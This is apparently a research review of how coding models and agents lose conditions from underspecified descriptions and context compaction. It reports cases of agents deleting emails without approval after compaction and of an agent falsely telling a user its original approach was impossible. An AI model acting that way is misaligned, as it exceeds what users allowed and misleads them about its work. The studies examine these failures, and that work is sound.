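Larbi and colleagues tested whether seven models could judge if a description is complete, using 300 original and 300 flawed descriptions. They scored the answers with a correlation that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, and the models scored between −0.1 and 0.47. Newer models may do better, but some incomplete descriptions, such as "Returns the smallest even number", give no sign that anything is missing.

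Another approach is to sample several programs from the same description and run them on the same inputs. If the description leaves a choice open, different samples may choose differently. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence I on a task as the probability that two sampled programs, Π₁ and Π₂, give different outputs on a random input X. When two programs disagree, at least one of them must differ from the intended function f*. This gives

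$$I = P(\Pi_1(X)\neq\Pi_2(X)) \;\le\; P(\Pi_1(X)\neq f^*(X)) + P(\Pi_2(X)\neq f^*(X)) = 2E$$

where E is the probability that a single sampled program is wrong on a random input. Any disagreement therefore proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, provided that each input has only one right output. Agreement proves nothing, because the inequality allows I to be zero when E is large.

Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and ran them on about 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs' outputs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On MBPP tasks where disagreement revealed no errors, the programs were still wrong on 19% of inputs, compared with 30% across all tasks. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate rose from 72% to 81% when the researchers sampled 50 programs instead of ten.

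Disagreement between samples is less likely to reveal a lost condition when the model usually fills the gap in the same wrong way. Suppose each program written from "returns the smallest even number" leaves out the −1 with probability q, independently of the others, and the inputs include a list with no even numbers. All ten samples then leave it out with probability q¹⁰, which is 0.1% if q is 0.5, 35% if q is 0.9, and 90% if q is 0.99.

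### When every sample makes the same mistake

Richter and Papadakis call it "detrimental semantic collapse" when every sampled program behaves the same way and none is correct. They measured how often this happened with ten samples per problem. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, as percentages of all problems:

| Benchmark | Original text: all agree and are wrong | Underspecified text: all agree | Underspecified text: all agree and are wrong |
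|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (incomplete version) | 11.1 | 56.1 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.0 | 76.2 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4 | 53.3 | 31.9 |

On the incomplete MBPP+ descriptions, all ten programs agreed in 56.1% of cases and agreed on a wrong answer in 32.3% of all cases, so unanimous programs were more likely to be wrong than right. Agreement was much more reliable on HumanEval+, where the examples in the prompt could settle many of the missing details. Wrong agreement was also common on LiveCodeBench because the problems are hard. Missing text had little to do with it, since the rate was the same with the original descriptions.

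Incomplete descriptions made the samples more varied on average, but not for every problem. One MBPP problem requires the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, while the tests expect the largest integer. The original description didn't specify which, so the model didn't drop a detail. But a summary that lost the word "integer" would create the same ambiguity, and all the samples would again agree.

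Taking more samples helps only a little. Increasing the number of samples from ten to 25 lowered the rate of unanimous wrong answers on the original MBPP+ descriptions from 11.1% to 8.5%. About 300 agreeing samples would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model writes a different version less than 1% of the time, but the version they agree on could still be wrong.

Some systems use disagreement among sampled programs to decide when to ask the user a question. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that knew the intended program and played the user. On the incomplete MBPP+ descriptions, asking questions raised the success rate from 32.7% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% for the original text. The system asked nothing on nearly a third of the problems because the first ten programs agreed on a wrong answer. When it did ask, it asked about whatever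 the programs disagreed on, which could be an unimportant edge case while all of them shared a larger error.

### Tests with the same omission

A model can also check its code by writing its own tests. This has worked for ranking candidate solutions since the ChatGPT era. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, had ChatGPT write 200 solutions, 50 sets of formal conditions and 100 tests for each problem, then chose the solution most consistent with the rest. This raised its HumanEval+ score from 58.8% to as much as 74.4%. But they point out that the same model writes both the tests and the code, so there is no general reason to trust the tests more.

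The *Coding Triangle* experiments show how misleading such tests can be. Solutions passed the model's own tests more often than the official ones. The gap was "up to" 40% when the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. This should mean a difference of 40 percentage points between the two pass rates, not that 40% of solutions were wrong. When a correct human solution supplied the expected outputs, the largest gap was only 5 points. The two kinds of test used different inputs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that wrong expected outputs were a bigger problem than missing inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that the models' own tests still caught some errors.

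The worked example shows how both checks can fail together. A model sees only "returns the smallest even number" and writes ten programs. Their wording differs, but all of them pick out the even numbers and take the minimum, which raises an error if there are none. The model then writes four tests from the same sentence:

| Input | All ten programs | Expected output in the model's test | Original function |
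|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 2, 7] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [8, 6, 10] | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| [−4, 6] | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| [3, 5] | error | error | −1 |

The programs always give the same outputs and pass all four tests, but their fidelity on these inputs is only one half. The tests include a negative number and a list with no even numbers, the inputs most likely to expose the missing conditions. These inputs don't reveal the problem because the tests' expected outputs also come from the incomplete sentence.

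Solving this requires expected outputs from a source other than the description, as in a round trip. Better coverage can't do it, and neither can an eleventh sample with the same default. Even one example carried over from the specification can be enough. If the description included "[3, 5] gives −1", all ten programs would fail that test, although the missing filter would still go unnoticed.

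## Coding agents that work from their own summaries

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code to complete a task. Along the way it may write a plan to follow, instructions for a second agent, or a summary to replace a long history. Any of these can leave out a condition from the user's request, just as a docstring can leave out the −1.

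Suppose a user writes: "Add a function that returns the smallest positive even number in a list, or −1 if there is none. Show it to me before you use it in `report.py`." An agent could then write the following:

| Step | What the agent writes | Lost condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Write a function for the smallest positive even number, show it to the user, then use it in `report.py` | return −1 if there is none |
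| Assignment for a second agent | Write a function that returns the smallest even number | only positive numbers |
| Summary of the session so far | Function written, tests pass. Next step: use it in `report.py` | show it to the user first |

The first agent can still find the −1 in the user's message, but the second agent sees only its assignment and can't recover the word "positive". Once the summary replaces the history, the first agent may no longer have the user's message either, so it would have no reason to wait.

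Agents need such summaries because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name), stays within this limit. When the conversation nears the limit, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, then replaces the conversation with the summary. Most popular agents use the same method, which is called compaction. Codex also warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

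Some details never reach the summariser. The request for a summary has to fit into the window too, so the agent in *FrogNano* (2026) reserves a fifth of the window for the summary and removes the oldest turns if the rest is still too long. With a window of 100,000 tokens and a history of 90,000, it would remove at least 10,000 tokens of early work. It does copy the user's original task unchanged into the new history. The agents in *FOCUS* (2026) also keep the original request. Their prompt limits the summary to about 682 words and includes a warning that anything the model leaves out "is gone for good".

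### User conditions lost in compaction

The most direct measurements come from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "don't act until I tell you to". An agent can lose such an instruction and carry on smoothly because the main goal makes sense without it.

In their opening experiment, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion, with exactly that instruction. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the instruction survived. So the loss clearly mattered, but in most cases the agent waited anyway.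 (The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tests.)

For the main test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Some of the histories were artificial. Each chat, for example, was made by joining more than 100 separate conversations.

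The part of the study closest to ordinary coding used 126 constraints that were already in GitHub issues, along with records of agents resolving those issues. No method kept more than 36 of the constraints (28.6%). But each record has only one user message, so an agent that copies the original request into its new history, as FrogNano does, would presumably have kept them all. Some of the constraints may also have stopped mattering by the time of compaction.

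The results give some evidence that summaries lose constraints because they are too short. When the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same length, and fewer constraints survived. Summary length can't be the only cause, though, because constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the beginning. An instruction to look out for constraints helped, but fewer than 40% of those in the chats survived even then.

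A separate list worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages and copied each constraint into a list, which the system attached to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the model followed them on 93% to 96% of two-choice test questions, up from about 54%. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, by Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), recommends that whole teams do something similar by keeping the specification in a version-controlled document, outside any conversation. That should protect the specification from compaction, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test this.

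### A decision that the summary reversed

A list of the user's instructions doesn't preserve what the agent works out for itself. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examine a session in which a user complained that text copied from a terminal program had stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept the program's own copy function, which would solve the problem the way the user wanted. Its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension. Afterwards, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

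Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before the compaction and counted how often the agent still built the original solution:

| What the agent had after compaction | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Full history (no compaction) | 15 of 15 | not tested |
| Its own messages word for word, a list of its actions, and a search tool for the whole session | 24 of 35 | not tested |
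| The same, but the search tool can't reach its earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 | 14 of 20 |
| Shortened extracts from the history, with a search tool | 12 of 35 | not in the main test |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 | 0 of 20 |

The summaries omitted the decision, and 26 of the 35 that Qwen wrote also stated falsely and without qualification that an extension could not intercept the copy function. The decision was missing from the summariser's input because the agent had made it in its private reasoning, which the software doesn't pass on. Some agents then treated the false claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way to intercept the function. A longer summary of the same material might well have contained the same error.

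These rates are for different ways of compacting a single session, which Woolford and Suzuki chose because it had gone wrong. The rates therefore don't show how often compaction reverses a decision in ordinary use. Woolford and Suzuki also designed the word-for-word method that did best.

### Notes that shrink when a model rewrites them

Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, such as useful strategies and warnings about common mistakes. *Agentic Context Engineering*, by Zhang and colleagues, is about these notes and discusses the brevity bias of prompt optimisers mentioned earlier. Its evidence for the bias comes from *The Prompt Alchemist* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, which is about prompts for writing software tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, the optimisers kept producing nearly the same short instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

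The search that Gao and colleagues describe can settle too early on a prompt that is only slightly better than its neighbours. This could happen with a long prompt too, so a preference for short text may not be the reason. The difference between prompts was also small in their ChatGPT comparison, where tests from the best prompt ran 24.46% of the lines in the code and tests from the worst ran 21.92%.

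Zhang and colleagues also describe "context collapse", which can happen when a model rewrites all of its notes after every task. In their example from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

Without any notes, accuracy was 63.7%. Lost information can explain a fall to about that level but not below it, so either the remaining 122 tokens misled the agent or part of the drop was chance. This is a single case, and the paper doesn't report how often such collapses happen.

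Their remedy is to stop rewriting. One model role attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into short separate notes. Ordinary code then adds these to the collection, so no model has to reproduce the old notes. Each note has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm. A later step removes duplicates by comparing meanings. (That step could in principle reintroduce the problem, since "returns the smallest even number" and "returns the smallest positive even number" look much alike to such a comparison.)

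The method beat the alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial analysis, and it cut the time needed to update the notes by 86.9%. In separate tests, adding notes in small pieces contributed to the gain, but so did the role that draws the lessons and repeated passes over the same tasks. The 10.6% and 8.6% gains therefore don't measure the effect of keeping details alone.

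The notes discussed here record lessons rather than describe functions. They may be the only record of a lesson, whereas someone can find a −1 missing from a docstring by going back to the code. Rewriting the whole text is risky in both cases because each new version can lose details, as in the repeated round trips of IdentityChain. A detail in a separate note stays until something deletes it. An agent could maintain a specification in the same way, by adding and correcting single conditions instead of rewriting the whole text.

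### Short and detailed summaries

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for errors in the summaries from 15 failed runs. The agents were doing web research, not coding. One summary could have several faults:

| Fault in the summary | Runs |
|---|---|
| States something uncertain as definite | 10 of 15 |
| Draws a firm conclusion from too little evidence | 9 of 15 |
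| Leaves out approaches that had already failed | 7 of 15 |
| Leaves out important findings | 7 of 15 |

Overstatement was at least as common as omission in this sample, and a preference for brevity doesn't explain the overstatement well. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether summaries from successful runs had the same faults.

A larger comparison in the same paper suggests that the overstatement did harm. When agents had only summaries of their earlier work, 63.7% of them answered before running out of steps, and those answers scored 37.4%. When the old history was deleted instead, 29.3% answered in time, and their answers scored 56.0%. The summaries therefore made many more agents answer in time but raised the overall score only slightly, from 25.0% to 27.7%.

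A summary can also carry experience from one coding task to another. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bug to fix, along with either the full record of an earlier attempt at a related bug or just the summary at the end of it. In some runs they picked the related bug, and in others the agent could choose from the whole collection.

| What the agent received | Average length in tokens | Bugs fixed |
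|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | none | 26 of 99 |
| Full record of the related bug | 25,634 | 27 of 99 |
| Summary of the related bug | 217 | 34 of 99 |
| Access to all the full records | varied | 26 of 99 |
| Access to all the summaries | varied | 22 of 99 |

The short summary did better than a record more than 100 times as long. The gain from 26 to 34 could be chance, since that test had only 99 bugs. But in a test with 376 bugs, all five agents did better with the right summary, by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Agents struggled to choose the right summary themselves, finding the related bug only 36% of the time.

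Zhu and colleagues also argue that detailed summaries are better than brief ones, and compare how two memory tools recorded the same bug. Mem0 noted only that limiting the choices in a form field could produce duplicate options. LangMem added the cause, a database query that returned the same object several times, which would clearly be more useful to a programmer. LangMem's records also led to the right earlier bug in 73% of cases, against 39% for Mem0. But the paper doesn't report how many bugs were fixed with LangMem, so it doesn't show that the extra detail improved the code. It does report this for Supermemory and OpenViking. Agents fixed 30.3% of bugs with Supermemory's entries of about 30 tokens and 29.2% with OpenViking's entries of about 250 tokens, which fits the earlier finding that completeness matters more than length.

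These summaries describe a different bug, and the agent still has the full description of the one it has to fix. A missing detail makes a summary less helpful, but leaving a condition out of a compacted request can make the result wrong.

### What short text saves

If an agent resends its whole history at every turn, the cost grows with the square of the number of turns. Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, gives the arithmetic for n turns that each add t tokens:

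$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,t = t\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

An agent that resends its full history each turn, and adds 500 tokens to it each time, uses about 10 million input tokens over 200 turns. An agent that keeps its context at 4,000 tokens uses 800,000, about a thirteenth as many. Dadhich works for a company that sells a system for managing context, but the arithmetic is correct. The cost saving is usually smaller, because providers store text they have already processed and charge less to reuse it.

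Long contexts also make each new token more expensive. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found that three large open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compact their histories frequently on a range of tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, and found little or no loss of accuracy.

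These results are good evidence that compaction usually keeps what an agent needs to finish a well-defined coding task. They are consistent with the 17% survival rate for constraints, because the coding benchmarks run tests on the finished code, and an agent can pass those tests after ignoring an instruction like "show it to me first". The models were also stronger than most of those Wang and colleagues used as summarisers.

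A shorter history can even improve an agent's work, so keeping everything isn't automatically safer. Wan and colleagues found that models tend to imitate their own earlier responses, including the bad ones, and do so more as the history gets longer. Across eight games and simulated tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4% with its full history, 68.8% with summaries and 68.9% when the researchers just deleted most of the old turns at regular intervals. These are small models on simple tasks, and for a coding agent, deleting old turns could also delete the user's conditions.

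The sensible compromise is for an agent to shorten command output and abandoned attempts but copy the user's conditions word for word. Output and abandoned attempts take up a lot of room, and the agent can often recover them by running the command again. The user's conditions usually take only a few lines.

### A brevity instruction in a deployed agent

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 is a rare first-hand report of how a brevity instruction affected a widely used product. Anthropic tested the word limits described earlier, which covered final responses and the text between tool calls, internally for several weeks and found no decline. It found the 3% drop only after the release, when it ran more evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. Anthropic also blames the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", so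 the word limits may not explain all of the decline that users noticed.

The limits could also have caused problems later, though nobody seems to have tested this. Between tool calls, an agent writes down what it is about to do and why. In the session with the copy function, one such sentence turned out to be useful after compaction. It read "Let me check how the extension UI context is wired to the TUI instance" (the TUI is the program's terminal interface) and went on to name the part of the program to check. Among the 70 Qwen runs that had the agent's own messages but no access to its reasoning, 28 quoted or paraphrased this sentence. Of those, 21 (75%) built the original solution, compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%). The runs that used the sentence may have been more careful in general, but an agent that has to keep such remarks very short leaves itself less to find after compaction.

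Another fault in Anthropic's account made an agent lose its reasoning altogether. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests before Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The symptoms would have looked to users much like those of a poor summary, although no instruction to be brief was involved.

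It is hard to tell from user complaints how often agents lose conditions. The brevity instruction, the bug and a lower default level of reasoning reached different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline. Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. Woolford and Suzuki collected similar complaints about compaction, including that agents redid finished work and acted on plans still awaiting approval. Nobody knows how many sessions went well for each of these reports. Users also can't report a missing −1 that they haven't noticed, and they may blame compaction for an ordinary coding error.

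A reliable estimate would need a random sample of sessions. For each one, reviewers would list the user's conditions before compaction, check which ones the agent still had afterwards, and see whether its later work broke any. The 126 constraints from GitHub issues come closest to this, but in those sessions the user sent only one message, at the start. Real users often add conditions as they go, and copying the first message wouldn't preserve those.
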